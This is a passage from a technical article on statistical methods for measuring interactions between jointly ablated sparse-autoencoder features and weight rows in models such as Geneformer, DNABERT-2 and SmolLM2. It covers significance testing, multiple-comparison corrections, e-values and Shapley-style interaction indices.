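The ratio can also miss strong superadditivity. If the joint change were ten times as large in every cell, its mean and standard deviation would both grow tenfold, so d would stay the same. The table compares the ratios computed from mean changes and from d. In the AND and backup rows, the size of the joint change varies across cells, and each single change is a fixed fraction of it.

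| Pattern | Pairs, mean changes | Triplets, mean changes | Pairs, d | Triplets, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, independent across cells | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Additive, perfectly correlated across cells | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| AND: each single removal does as much as the joint one | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Partial backup: each single removal does a tenth as much as the joint one | 5 | 3.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
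| Kendiukhov's results | | | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Three different patterns, including strong backup, give identical ratios when computed from d. So the rarity of superadditive cases is also only weak evidence against backup, unless they are still rare when the ratios are computed from the unstandardised changes.

Standardisation distorts Kendiukhov's three-way interaction term as well. It is

d(ABC) − d(AB) − d(AC) − d(BC) + d(A) + d(B) + d(C)

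With unstandardised changes, this term would be zero if the effects were additive or included only pairwise interactions. But with standardised changes, it is √3 − 3√2 + 3 = +0.49 when the changes are additive and independent and each feature alone has d = 1. An analyst could mistake this for an interaction among all three features.

This argument assumes that the denominator of d is the spread of the changes. The triplet study describes d as a comparison of unaltered and ablated activations, so the denominator could instead be the spread of the activations themselves. That spread would be similar in every run, and additive effects would then give a ratio near 1. Kendiukhov divides by the spread of the changes in the circuit tracing, and the triplet study probably does the same. The close match with 0.71 and 0.58 supports this reading, though other patterns could produce the same numbers.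 Ratios computed from mean changes would settle the question without new runs, since computing d already requires the mean change.

Even a ratio of mean changes could fall below 1 without redundancy, because later SAE activations cannot be negative. Suppose a later feature has an activation of 1.5, and each of three earlier features adds 1 to the encoder's output before the cut-off at zero. Removing one earlier feature lowers the activation by 1, but removing two or three lowers it by only 1.5, to zero. The ratio is 0.75 for pairs and 0.50 for triplets, although the effects before the cut-off are additive.

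A simple chain from the earliest feature to the later ones could have the same effect. All eight triplets also combined features with the same or related annotations. Without triplets of unrelated features for comparison, we cannot tell from this result whether sharing a pathway has anything to do with the ratio.

### A pair that matters only when removed together

A clear case of superadditive removal comes from DNABERT-2, a model that learns to fill in hidden stretches of DNA. Tzanakakis and colleagues removed rows of weights from its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, rather than SAE features. Each row computes one entry of the layer's output vector, so setting the row to zero removes that entry at every position. The four runs are the same as for features.

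The readout was the model's loss on 256 stretches of human DNA, each 600 bases long, with 15% of the input hidden. Removing row 264 of layer 9 raised the loss by 0.0218, and removing row 294 of that layer raised it by 0.0064. Removing both raised it by 2.0400, about 72 times the sum of the separate increases. The contrast is 2.0400 − 0.0218 − 0.0064 = +2.0118. Since damage raises the loss, the positive sign means the effect of removal is superadditive. Testing each row alone would have made both look nearly irrelevant.

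These four losses fit the OR pattern, in which either row is enough. They would also fit a model that tolerates one disturbance of this size and fails under two. When Tzanakakis and colleagues halved the two rows instead of removing them, the contrast was +0.0528. If the contrast were proportional to the product of the two amounts removed, halving both rows would have left a quarter of it, about 0.50. The measured value is about a thirty-eighth of the contrast under full removal, so most of the interaction appears only as removal nears completion. An experimenter who used only partial removal would have found a real but small interaction and missed the failure. But Tzanakakis and colleagues warn that full removal can push a model into a breakdown that is weak evidence of how it normally works.

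They also tested whether interactions helped predict the effects of removing other combinations of rows, drawn from a fixed set of ten that included these two. They fitted a first-order model, with one effect per row, and a pairwise model, which added a term for each of the 45 pairs. They scored each model by R², the share of the variation in effects across unseen combinations that it explained.

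| Prediction | R², rows halved | R², rows removed |
|---|---|---|
| First-order model | 0.517 | 0.581 |
| Pairwise model | 0.888 | 0.790 |

With the rows halved, adding the measured single effects gave an R² of −0.023, slightly worse than predicting the average for every combination. The pairwise model had the smaller average error in all 100 alternative divisions of the data, at both strengths. Its largest pair term at both strengths was for rows 264 and 294. The data used for fitting did not include the direct test of this pair, so the two experiments support each other. The result covers only ten rows in one model, chosen for their unusually large outputs, and does not show how often such pairs occur.

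The same study found very different interactions within layer 7 of the language model SmolLM2-1.7B. The numbers are percentage increases in loss after removing rows from that layer, and the contrasts are in percentage points.

| Rows | First removed | Second removed | Both removed | I | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 698.9 | 287.2 | 866.6 | −119.5 | 0.88 |
| 227 and 749 | 698.9 | 2.2 | 772.9 | +71.8 | 1.10 |
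| 161 and 749 | 287.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | −287.3 | 0.007 |

The last pair fits neither the AND nor the OR. Removing row 161 alone severely damages the model, but removing row 749 as well almost completely repairs it. Row 161 is therefore needed only while row 749 is present. The ratio alone would class the pair as extremely subadditive and group it with an AND. The four readouts clearly distinguish the two, because in an AND, removing both rows does at least as much harm as removing either one.

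A bug could produce the same numbers, for instance if the code failed to restore a row after one run or to remove it in the next. Tzanakakis and colleagues therefore repeated all six conditions with separately written code that restored the rows from stored copies and measured the intact model's loss after each restoration. All the values were the same, the order of removal made no difference, and the intact loss matched to ten significant figures.

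They did not find the mechanism. Among the 19,900 pairs formed from the layer's 200 largest rows, these two rows are the most closely aligned, which counts against the simplest explanation, that they have opposite effects that cancel out. Identifying the cause would require tracing how each removal changes the activations in later layers.

Summarising a list of pairs by its median, as in the Geneformer experiment, can hide differences between the pairs. The median ratio for these three pairs is 0.88, which suggests mild subadditivity, even though one pair is superadditive and another shows near-complete repair.

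## Deciding whether an interaction is statistically significant

Measured pair contrasts are almost never exactly zero, even for unrelated features, so an experimenter needs a rule for deciding which contrasts to report as interactions. The right rule depends on what "significant" means, and researchers use the word for at least three different claims.

### Nonzero, large or unusual

Suppose that removing either feature A or feature B alone lowers a logit difference by 1.0 on average, and that the mean contrast over 200 prompts is +0.10. Calling this interaction significant could mean that the contrast differs from zero by more than sampling error, so that a new set of similar prompts would probably also give a positive mean. To support that claim, the experimenter needs to know how much the contrast varies across prompts.

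"Significant" could also mean that the contrast is large relative to the single effects. Here it is small, at 5% of their sum of 2.0. The evidence for a claim about relative size is the single effects and a confidence interval for the contrast, all in the same units. Using more prompts narrows the interval but does not make the interaction larger.

Finally, "significant" could mean that the contrast is larger than those of control pairs or random directions. If matched pairs of unrelated features typically have contrasts of 0.15, a contrast of 0.10 is unremarkable, however small its p-value. Testing this claim requires measuring many controls, which can be pairs of other features, random rotations of the same features (as in the work of Ma and colleagues), or random directions of matched size (as in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, 2026).

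A nonzero contrast is the weakest of the three findings. The later layers of a real network are not affine, so with enough prompts nearly every pair of features would have a contrast detectably different from zero.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows the value of controls in a test of single features from small Pythia language models. The study selected features that were unusually active on some concept, removed each one, and compared the increase in loss where the concept occurred with the increase elsewhere. A feature passed if the first increase exceeded the second by more than 1.96 standard errors and the loss on the concept itself had risen. Of the 405 features with usable data, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar firing rates and strengths. A one-sided threshold of 1.96 would pass at most 2.5% by chance, so the control results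 confirm that the test rarely passes unrelated features.

A comparison with controls has to use the spread between controls rather than the standard error of their mean, which shrinks as their number grows. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* compared each targeted removal with 20 control removals by a one-sample t-test, which uses the standard error. In the nine-feature case described earlier, accuracy after the control removals averaged 93.6%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Accuracy after the targeted removal was almost 19 standard deviations lower, so any test would detect the difference. But if the targeted accuracy had been 91%, the standard error of 4.0/√20 = 0.9 would have given t = 2.9 and p = 0.005, even though about a quarter of control sets would do at least as much damage.

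Ranking the tested pair among the controls avoids this problem. If b of c control pairs have a contrast at least as large as the tested pair's, then p = (1 + b)/(1 + c). With 20 controls, p cannot fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, so a strong claim needs hundreds of controls.

### What counts as one observation

With a fixed input and a fixed intervention, a forward pass always gives the same output, as Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. Repeating the four runs on the same prompt therefore adds no information. For the 200 prompts tested, the mean contrast is exact, apart from rounding. Sampling error arises because the experimenter wants to generalise to other prompts, so the prompt is the unit of sampling.

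Some readouts do contain randomness, such as the share of sampled completions that mention a topic. But completions of the same prompt resemble one another, so they are not independent observations. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* samples 48 completions from only six intervention prompts, eight from each. If m observations from the same prompt have correlation ρ, the variance of the overall mean is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. With 50 prompts, eight completions each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 4.5, so the 400 completions estimate the mean about as precisely as 89 independent ones would. The simplest remedy is to average within each prompt and treat the 50 averages as the data.

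Prompts can also resemble one another, for instance when a researcher inserts different names into a few templates. The researcher can then average within each template, or resample whole templates when computing an interval. Ignoring such groups can make a result look far more precise than it is. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports a 45% pass rate with a 95% interval of 29% to 58%, which allows for features that share a concept. Treating the 405 features as independent would give an interval of about 40% to 50%, a third as wide.

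Pooled results can also reflect differences between kinds of prompt. Guo and colleagues grouped their prompts by task, answer and length. When they pooled all prompts for a task, differences between the groups typically accounted for most of a probe's coefficient. A pair contrast may also vary between such groups, so the mean for each group is worth reporting.

### Testing a single pair

The test starts from one contrast per prompt, computed from that prompt's four runs. Anything that raises or lowers all four readouts equally, such as an easy question, cancels. With n prompts, a mean contrast of Ī and a standard deviation of s, the test statistic is

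t = Ī / (s/√n)

The table shows the result for a mean contrast of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.40.

| Prompts | Standard error | t | p (two-sided) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.057 | 1.8 | 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.028 | 3.5 | 0.0005 | 0.04 to 0.16 |

The t-test can be unreliable when there are few prompts and one or two have extreme contrasts. A sign-flip test makes weaker assumptions. It assumes that, without an interaction, a contrast of any given size is equally likely to be positive or negative. The test randomly flips or keeps the sign of each prompt's contrast, recalculates the mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of all the means, including the original, that are at least as far from zero as the original.

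A bootstrap gives an interval for the mean contrast. The computer draws n prompts from the original n with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates their mean contrast. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the means forms the interval. Ma and colleagues resample prompts in this way to compute their intervals.

Averaging absolute contrasts is a common mistake, because noise alone makes the average positive. Suppose each readout is a success rate estimated from 20 completions, and the true rate is 50% in all four runs, so the features don't interact. Each estimate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and the contrast has a standard error of 22 points. The average absolute contrast is then about 18 points. Averaging the absolute mean contrasts of many pairs introduces the same bias.

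A signed average can miss an interaction, because positive and negative contrasts on different prompts can cancel. One solution is to divide the prompts in advance by something that might change the sign, such as the model's confidence, and test each group separately. Another is to measure each prompt's contrast twice, with independent completions, multiply the two measurements, and average the products across prompts. Independent noise does not bias this average, so its expected value is the mean squared contrast. If the readouts are deterministic, one measurement per prompt is enough, and the experimenter can compare the mean squared contrast directly with that of control pairs.

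### Why interactions need more data

Suppose the readout of each run contains independent noise with variance σ². A single effect is the difference between two runs, so its variance is 2σ². The pair contrast combines four runs, so its variance is 4σ². The number of samples needed is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the effect. If a single effect has size δ and the interaction is a quarter as large, the interaction needs

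[4σ²/(δ/4)²] ÷ [2σ²/δ²] = 2 × 16 = 32

times as many samples. If 25 samples are enough to detect the single effect, the interaction needs 800. Even an interaction as large as the single effect needs twice as many samples.

This calculation suits sampled completions, where each run has its own noise. With deterministic readouts on the same prompts, the requirement can be much lower. The single effects may vary widely from prompt to prompt, but if they add exactly on each one, the contrast is always zero and has no variance.

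It is therefore better to measure s in a small pilot and calculate the number of prompts from it:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² s²/I²

Here I is the smallest contrast worth detecting. z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the contrast. With I = 0.10 and s = 0.40, the formula gives 126 prompts.

### Testing many pairs at once

A dictionary of 1,000 features contains 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 pairs. If none of them interacted, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about 25,000 false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that the usual interventions on SAE features don't control for false positives, even when researchers test thousands of features one at a time. Testing pairs makes the problem worse because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

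The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on one another. For the 120 pairs from 16 features, the threshold is 0.05/120 = 0.00042. The pair in the example, with p = 0.0005 on 200 prompts, narrowly misses it. The pair would pass if p were calculated using the normal distribution instead of the t distribution, because p would then be 0.00041.

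Tightening the threshold to correct for more tests adds relatively few prompts per pair. With the same contrast and standard deviation, an 80% chance of detection takes 126 prompts for one test, 306 for 120 tests and 609 for 499,500 tests. The number of pairs adds far more compute, since running 609 prompts for each of 499,500 pairs would take about 304 million joint ablations.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported pairs. The experimenter sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and reports the k pairs with the smallest p-values as significant. With 120 pairs, the limit for the second-smallest p-value is 0.00083, so the pair with p = 0.0005 passes if at least one other pair has a p-value below that limit.

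The choice between Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg depends on how the results will be used. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tested 24,576 features of GPT-2 with the Holm–Bonferroni method, a slightly more powerful version of Bonferroni, because its next step needed strict control of errors for each feature more than a long list of discoveries. Guo and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg within each task to select candidates, and *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) used it to compare ablation effects with random controls. For pairs, Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screen, and Bonferroni suits a short list that the experimenter will interpret pair by pair.

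Tests of pairs that share a feature are not independent, because the contrasts for A with B and for A with C both use the run with everything kept and the run with A removed. Two of the four terms in each contrast are therefore identical, which gives the contrasts a correlation of 1/2 if each run has independent noise. Under the same assumption, pairs with no feature in common have a correlation of 1/4, because they still share the unaltered run. With 1,000 features, A belongs to 999 pairs, so one unusual prompt on which removing A breaks the model could distort all 999 contrasts. False positives will tend to cluster around a few features, which an analyst could mistake for hubs of interaction.

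The Bonferroni correction remains valid when the tests are dependent in this way. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is usually guaranteed to control the false discovery rate only when the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence, and pair contrasts may not meet either condition. A more cautious version allows any kind of dependence by dividing the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of pairs tested. That sum is about 5.4 for 120 pairs and 13.7 for 499,500.

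Sign-flip tests need enough flips to reach such small p-values. With B random flips, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so testing 120 pairs requires at least 2,399 flips per pair, and testing 499,500 pairs requires about 10 million per pair. The number of prompts also limits how small the p-value can be, because n prompts allow only 2ⁿ sign patterns. A two-sided test therefore needs at least 13 prompts to pass the threshold for 120 pairs and 25 prompts for 499,500.

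A method that needs less computation flips the signs for all pairs together. Each flip applies the same pattern of sign changes across prompts to every pair, and the computer records the largest absolute t among the pairs. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the threshold for every pair. A few thousand flips are enough, and the threshold automatically accounts for features shared between pairs. The method requires no new model runs if the experimenter has stored every prompt's contrast.

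### Selecting pairs and testing them on the same data

Corrections for multiple testing work only if they count every pair the researcher looked at. Suppose 120 pairs have no interaction, and a researcher picks the one with the largest contrast and tests it alone on the same prompts. If the tests were independent, the median |t| of the selected pair would be about 2.8 (p = 0.006). With 499,500 pairs, it would be about 4.8. The estimated size of the interaction is also too large, because selection favours pairs whose sampling error happened to increase the contrast.

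Using separate prompts for selection and testing solves both problems. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects using 1,755 others. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* divided its data into three parts, for training the SAE, interpreting its features and testing them. If ten pairs pass selection, the test on new prompts needs to correct for only those ten.

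The same applies to less visible choices. If an experimenter tries every combination of three layers, two replacement values and two readouts, then reports the one with the clearest interaction, they have run 12 tests per pair. Asiaee recommends reporting both the uncorrected estimates and the corrected intervals so that readers can see how much selection affects the conclusion.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

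Checking the results as prompts are added and stopping once p falls below 0.05 saves model runs but invalidates an ordinary significance test. With ten equally spaced checks, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 19%.

E-values allow researchers to check for significance repeatedly. An e-value is a non-negative number computed from the data. If the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 and the probability that it reaches 20 is at most 1/20, so an e-value of 20 or more is significant at the 5% level. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes two laboratories with e-values of 7.3 and 8.7. Neither result is significant alone, but if they come from independent tests of the same hypothesis, their product of about 64 is significant.

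One way to construct an e-value is to bet on the contrasts. The experimenter starts with a wealth of 1 and, before seeing each prompt's contrast x, chooses a stake λ. The contrast must lie between −1 and 1. The wealth after n prompts is

W = (1 + λ₁x₁)(1 + λ₂x₂)…(1 + λₙxₙ)

If the true mean is zero, no choice of stakes can make the expected wealth exceed 1. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the experimenter can stop as soon as it does and call the interaction significant at the 5% level. For example, if the contrast is 0.2 on every prompt and the stake λ is always 0.5, the wealth grows by 10% per prompt and passes 20 after 32 prompts.

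In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera (2026) proposed an anytime-valid test for single features, based on paired ablations. To test many features, Khera uses e-BH, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values. It selects the features with the k largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the kth largest e-value is at least m/(0.05k) and m is the number of features tested. Unlike Benjamini–Hochberg, e-BH remains valid under any dependence between tests, which makes it attractive for testing pairs that share features.

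On a synthetic task with known answers, Khera's procedure made no false discoveries in ten repetitions. On GPT-2, using sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something, the procedure selected six of 89 candidate features. Five already had published interpretations that fit the task. An alternative method, which compares each feature with an artificial copy that has similar correlations, selected none.

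A version for pairs would replace the paired difference with the four-run contrast. If each readout lies between 0 and 1, the contrast can range from −2 to 2, so the experimenter has to halve it before betting. Logit differences have no fixed range, and Asiaee suggests clipping such quantities. But clipping each readout can create an interaction. Readouts of 4, 2, 2 and 0 are additive, but clipping them at 3 gives 3, 2, 2 and 0, which have a contrast of −1. Clipping the contrast instead avoids this but can change its mean. If the contrast is +0.5 on nine prompts in ten and −4.5 on the tenth, its mean is zero, but after clipping at ±1 the mean is +0.35.

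A pair test also has to detect interactions of either sign. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), a study of how language models interpret context-dependent words, places two bets on the same paired differences, one that their mean is positive and one that it is negative. This doubles the number of tests, so the larger wealth must reach 40 instead of 20.

Each step must use new, independent prompts, so prompts from one template should be combined into a single bet on their average contrast. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) stresses that being able to check results repeatedly does not remove the problem of testing many hypotheses. If only one of 120 pairs interacts, that pair would need an e-value of 2,400 under e-BH. In the example with 10% growth, reaching that value would take 82 prompts, instead of the 32 needed when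 testing a single pair.

Whether an interval excludes zero can also depend on how it is computed. Asiaee compared two simplified versions of a digit classifier and estimated a difference of −0.033 in how well they matched the original. An interval based only on the possible range of scores extended 0.067 in each direction and included zero. A betting interval, which adapts to the observed variance, extended only 0.016 and excluded it.

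### Supporting a claim of additivity

To support the claim that two features are additive, the experimenter has to show that any interaction is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. In an equivalence test at the 5% level, this means that the 90% confidence interval for the mean contrast must lie between minus and plus the margin. A contrast that does not differ significantly from zero is not evidence of additivity, because the sample may be too small to detect an interaction.

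In the example, the single effects sum to 2.0, so a 10% margin is ±0.20. With 200 prompts, the 90% interval for the contrast runs from 0.05 to 0.15, which is within this margin. The pair therefore counts as approximately additive, even though its contrast differs significantly from zero in a single test, because the interaction is real but small. With a margin of ±0.05, it would not count as approximately additive.

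Narrower margins require more prompts. If the true mean contrast is zero and the standard deviation is 0.40, about 34 prompts give an 80% chance of passing with a margin of ±0.20, but a margin of ±0.05 requires about 550.

Even when the mean contrast is close to zero, the effects may also not add on individual prompts. If the contrasts follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.40, only 38% of prompts have a contrast within ±0.20. Predicting the effect of joint removal on each prompt requires a second criterion, such as at least 90% of prompts having a contrast within the margin.

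Positive controls can show whether a test could have found an interaction. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used directions that should affect a chosen word according to the model's gradients. In two of its four configurations, the test detected 90% of them. In the other two, removing these directions often had the wrong relative effect, so the controls could not establish the test's sensitivity there. For pairs, one can check the statistics with little compute by adding a known contrast to the stored data of control pairs and counting how often the test detects it.

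### Fixed cut-offs

Some researchers use fixed cut-offs instead of tests. When tracing links between Geneformer features, Kendiukhov kept a link if the absolute value of Cohen's d exceeded 0.5 and consistency exceeded 0.7. Consistency is the share of cells in which the later feature's change has the same sign as the mean change. Kendiukhov calls these cut-offs "somewhat arbitrary".

A fixed cut-off on d represents stronger evidence in larger samples, because t = d√n. The first tracing study used 200 cells, so d = 0.5 corresponds to t = 7.1, which would almost never occur by chance. The exhaustive study of one layer used the same cut-offs with 20 cells, where d = 0.5 corresponds to t = 2.2 and p = 0.04. A link with a true d of 0.3 would have a measured d above 0.5 about 0.2% of the time with 200 cells and about 19% of the time with 20.

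The exhaustive study examined 4,065 removed features and 13,824 possible targets, or about 56 million combinations, and reported 1,393,850 links. If variation in every target were normally distributed and no true links existed, the cut-off on d alone would accept about 2.1 million combinations by chance. The real number of chance links must be lower, because the consistency rule removes some and targets that are never active cannot pass.

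The results for separate layers give a better estimate of how many links are due to chance. Kendiukhov found an average of 171 links per removed feature in layer 6 and 63 in layer 17. If chance links were equally common in all three layers measured, there could be at most 63 per feature in each layer, or 55% of the total. The study with 200 cells also found about 62 links per feature in layer 17, and chance should have contributed almost none of them. This suggests that most of the links are real, although that study covered only features with rich annotations. A sign-flip test would settle this, but it needs the change in every cell, and the tracing method stored only running means and variances.

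Applied to pair contrasts, the same cut-offs could wrongly reject some pairs and wrongly accept others. The example pair has d = 0.25 and, if its contrasts are normally distributed, a consistency of about 0.6, so it would be rejected in any large sample, however small its p-value. A pair with a mean contrast of 0.001 logits and a standard deviation of 0.001 would pass easily, although its interaction is negligible, because d measures how consistent a contrast is, regardless of its size. It would be more useful to set a minimum contrast in the units of the readout and require the end of the confidence interval nearest zero to exceed it. For the example pair on 200 prompts, that end is 0.04 logits, or 2% of the summed single effects.

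## How a pair's score depends on the other features present

The four runs used to compute a pair's contrast differ only in features A and B. All the other features, called the background, stay fixed. The contrast can change with the background, so a pair has a separate contrast for each background.

### Three features, any one of which is enough

Suppose the readout is min(1, a + b + c), so it is 1 as long as at least one of the features A, B and C remains.

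| Background | y(AB) | y(A) | y(B) | y(none) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C kept | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C removed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A and B act as an OR pair when C is removed, but while C is present, removing A, B or both does not change the readout. An experimenter who removes at most two features at a time would find no interaction in any of the three pairs. All three features would also look irrelevant, although removing them together lowers the readout from 1 to 0.

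Removing a third feature can also make an interaction disappear. If the output needs A, B and C, the contrast of A and B is +1 with C kept and 0 with C removed.

The three-way interaction is the change in a pair's contrast when a third feature is added. In the OR example it is 0 − (−1) = +1. *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* (Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal) shows that this change is the same whichever of the three features is added. For example, adding C changes the contrast of A and B by as much as adding A changes the contrast of B and C. A pair's contrast therefore depends on the background only if the pair takes part in an interaction of three or more features.

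Kendiukhov's triplet experiment in Geneformer produced the data needed to check whether one feature in a triplet was hiding an interaction between the other two. The seven removals and the unaltered run give each pair's contrast with the third feature kept and with it removed. Comparing the two contrasts would reveal such an interaction if both were computed from unstandardised changes.

Results from a language model suggest that background dependence is common enough to matter. Ma and colleagues removed many subsets of 16 features at layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B in a greater-than comparison task. For the median prompt, single-feature effects left about 32% of the variation in the readout unexplained, and adding one fixed term per pair reduced this to 10%. If no contrast depended on its background, the pair terms would have left only fitting error.

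### Averaging over backgrounds

To define the contrast for any background, let K be the number of features under study and T the set of features kept besides A and B. Then

I(T) = y(T, A, B) − y(T, A) − y(T, B) + y(T)

where y lists which of the K features the model keeps. Everything outside the K features stays in place. This is the second difference of the readout on background T, and each pair has 2^(K−2) such backgrounds.

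An interaction index scores a pair by taking a weighted average of these contrasts. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how much groups of players can earn together. Here the features are the players and the readout is the payoff. Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, argue that comparing two players' joint payoff with their separate payoffs is not enough to measure their interaction, because the players may also join larger groups.

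Four indices are in common use. If t is the number of features in T, their scores for A and B are

Banzhaf = Σ I(T) / 2^(K−2)

Shapley = Σ I(T) × t! (K − t − 2)! / (K − 1)!

Shapley–Taylor = Σ I(T) × 2 t! (K − t − 1)! / K!

Faith-Shap = Σ I(T) × 6 (t + 1)! (K − t − 1)! / (K + 1)!

where each sum runs over all backgrounds. The weights of each index add up to 1, so the indices differ only in which backgrounds count most.

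The Banzhaf index treats all backgrounds as equally likely, as if a coin toss decided whether to keep each of the other features. The Shapley index treats all background sizes as equally likely, and all backgrounds of the same size as equally likely. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens give this interpretation of both indices in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) defines a pair's score by adding the features one at a time in random order. The background for features A and B is the set of features added before both of them, so small backgrounds count more than large ones.

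*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) fits a pairwise model to predict the readout for each subset of features that is kept. The fit must be exact for the full set and the empty set, and it gives extra weight to subsets close to either. Each pair's score is its coefficient in the fitted model.

The table shows how each index distributes its weight when K = 16, so that each pair has 14 other features around it.

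| Index | None of the 14 kept | 5 to 9 kept | All 14 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 0.006% | 82% | 0.006% |
| Shapley | 6.7% | 33% | 6.7% |
| Shapley–Taylor | 12.5% | 33% | 0.8% |
| Faith-Shap | 2.2% | 46% | 2.2% |

### Why the indices disagree

In the three-feature example, the contrast is −1 on one background and 0 on the other. The Banzhaf and Shapley indices both give ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0 = −½. They agree because there is only one background of each size, so weighting the sizes equally also weights the backgrounds equally.

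From four features on, they differ. If any one of four features is enough, the contrast of A and B is −1 when both other features are removed and 0 on the other three backgrounds. The Banzhaf index gives the empty background a weight of 1/4. The Shapley index gives it 1/3, because it is the only background of its size and there are three sizes. The gap widens quickly as K grows:

| Features, any one enough | Banzhaf | Shapley | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
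|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.67 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| 16 | −0.00006 | −0.067 | −0.125 | −0.022 |

With 16 interchangeable features, a pair's Shapley score is more than a thousand times its Banzhaf score. An experimenter using the Banzhaf index would almost certainly miss that the two features back each other up, because a random background nearly always contains another feature that is enough to produce the effect.

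The indices can even give the same pair scores with different signs. Tsai and colleagues give an example with 11 features, in which the readout is zero if the model keeps fewer than two of them. Otherwise, it is the number of features kept, minus 0.1 for every pair among them. The contrast of any two features is +1.9 with no other feature present, −1.1 with one other and −0.1 with two or more. All four indices correctly average these same contrasts, but the Shapley–Taylor score is +0.10, the Shapley score is 0, the Faith-Shap score is −0.09 and the Banzhaf score is −0.11.

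A pair can also score zero because large contrasts cancel. Dhamdhere and colleagues discuss a majority vote. With three features, A, B and C, the readout is 1 when the model keeps at least two. The contrast for A and B is +1 without C, because a readout of 1 then requires both, and −1 with C, because either one is enough. The Shapley and Banzhaf scores are both zero, although A and B interact strongly on both backgrounds.

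Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this a drawback of the Shapley index, since their own index, Shapley–Taylor, gives each pair +1/3. But that value depends on whether the sets list the features kept or the features removed. Listing the removed features turns small sets into large ones and changes the same pair's Shapley–Taylor score to −1/3. The other three indices give each background the same weight as its complement among the remaining features, so their pair scores do not change. Anyone reporting Shapley–Taylor scores therefore has to specify which features the sets list.

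### What happens to interactions of three or more features

An index for pairs also has to deal with interactions among larger groups. Suppose that some group of m features adds 1 to the readout when all of them are present and nothing otherwise. Each pair within the group then receives part of this effect:

| Index | Score of each pair | m = 3 | m = 4 | Sum over pairs, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
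| Banzhaf | 1/2^(m−2) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.5 |
| Shapley | 1/(m − 1) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 2/(m(m − 1)) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 6/(m(m + 1)) | 1/2 | 3/10 | 1.8 |

The Shapley–Taylor index, when limited to single features and pairs (order two), divides the whole effect equally among the pairs. Its score for a single feature is the effect of adding that feature when all the others are absent. The single and pair scores add up to the total effect of the K features.

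Faith-Shap scores have the same total, but the index also adjusts the single-feature scores. For a group of three features, each pair scores 1/2 and each single feature scores −1/6, so the total is 3/2 − 1/2 = 1.

The Banzhaf and Shapley indices score groups of three or more features as well as pairs, so a three-way effect appears in the scores of the pairs and again in the score of the triplet. Adding up all these scores would count that effect several times, so the pair scores are not shares of a fixed total.

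A pair score alone therefore cannot show whether an interaction belongs to the pair or to a larger group. In the three-feature example, the contrast of A and B is −1 when C is absent, and the three-way interaction is +1. The Shapley–Taylor score of −2/3 is −1 plus a third of the three-way interaction, and the scores of −1/2 are −1 plus half of it. If there are no interactions of three or more features, a pair has the same contrast whichever other features are present, and all four indices agree.

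### Which score fits which question

An experimenter needs the contrast with everything else intact to find out what happens when these two features are removed from the working model. Fujimoto and colleagues call this contrast the external interaction index. A contrast of zero does not show that the two features have unrelated roles, because a third feature may be acting as a backup. Checking a suspected backup takes only four more runs, the same ones repeated with that feature removed.

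An average over backgrounds better describes how two features combine in general. The Banzhaf index is the natural choice for predicting the effects of removing random subsets. Tsai and colleagues prove that it equals the pair term in the pairwise model with the smallest squared error when all subsets count equally. Ma and colleagues sampled subsets with equal probability, so the pair terms of their models estimate Banzhaf scores.

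The drawback of the Banzhaf score is that a typical subset leaves out half of the features, which may put the model far from any state it normally reaches. Ma and colleagues also ran a version that kept each feature with probability 0.75. Its average contrast reflects less disruption than the Banzhaf score, but more than the contrast with all the other features intact.

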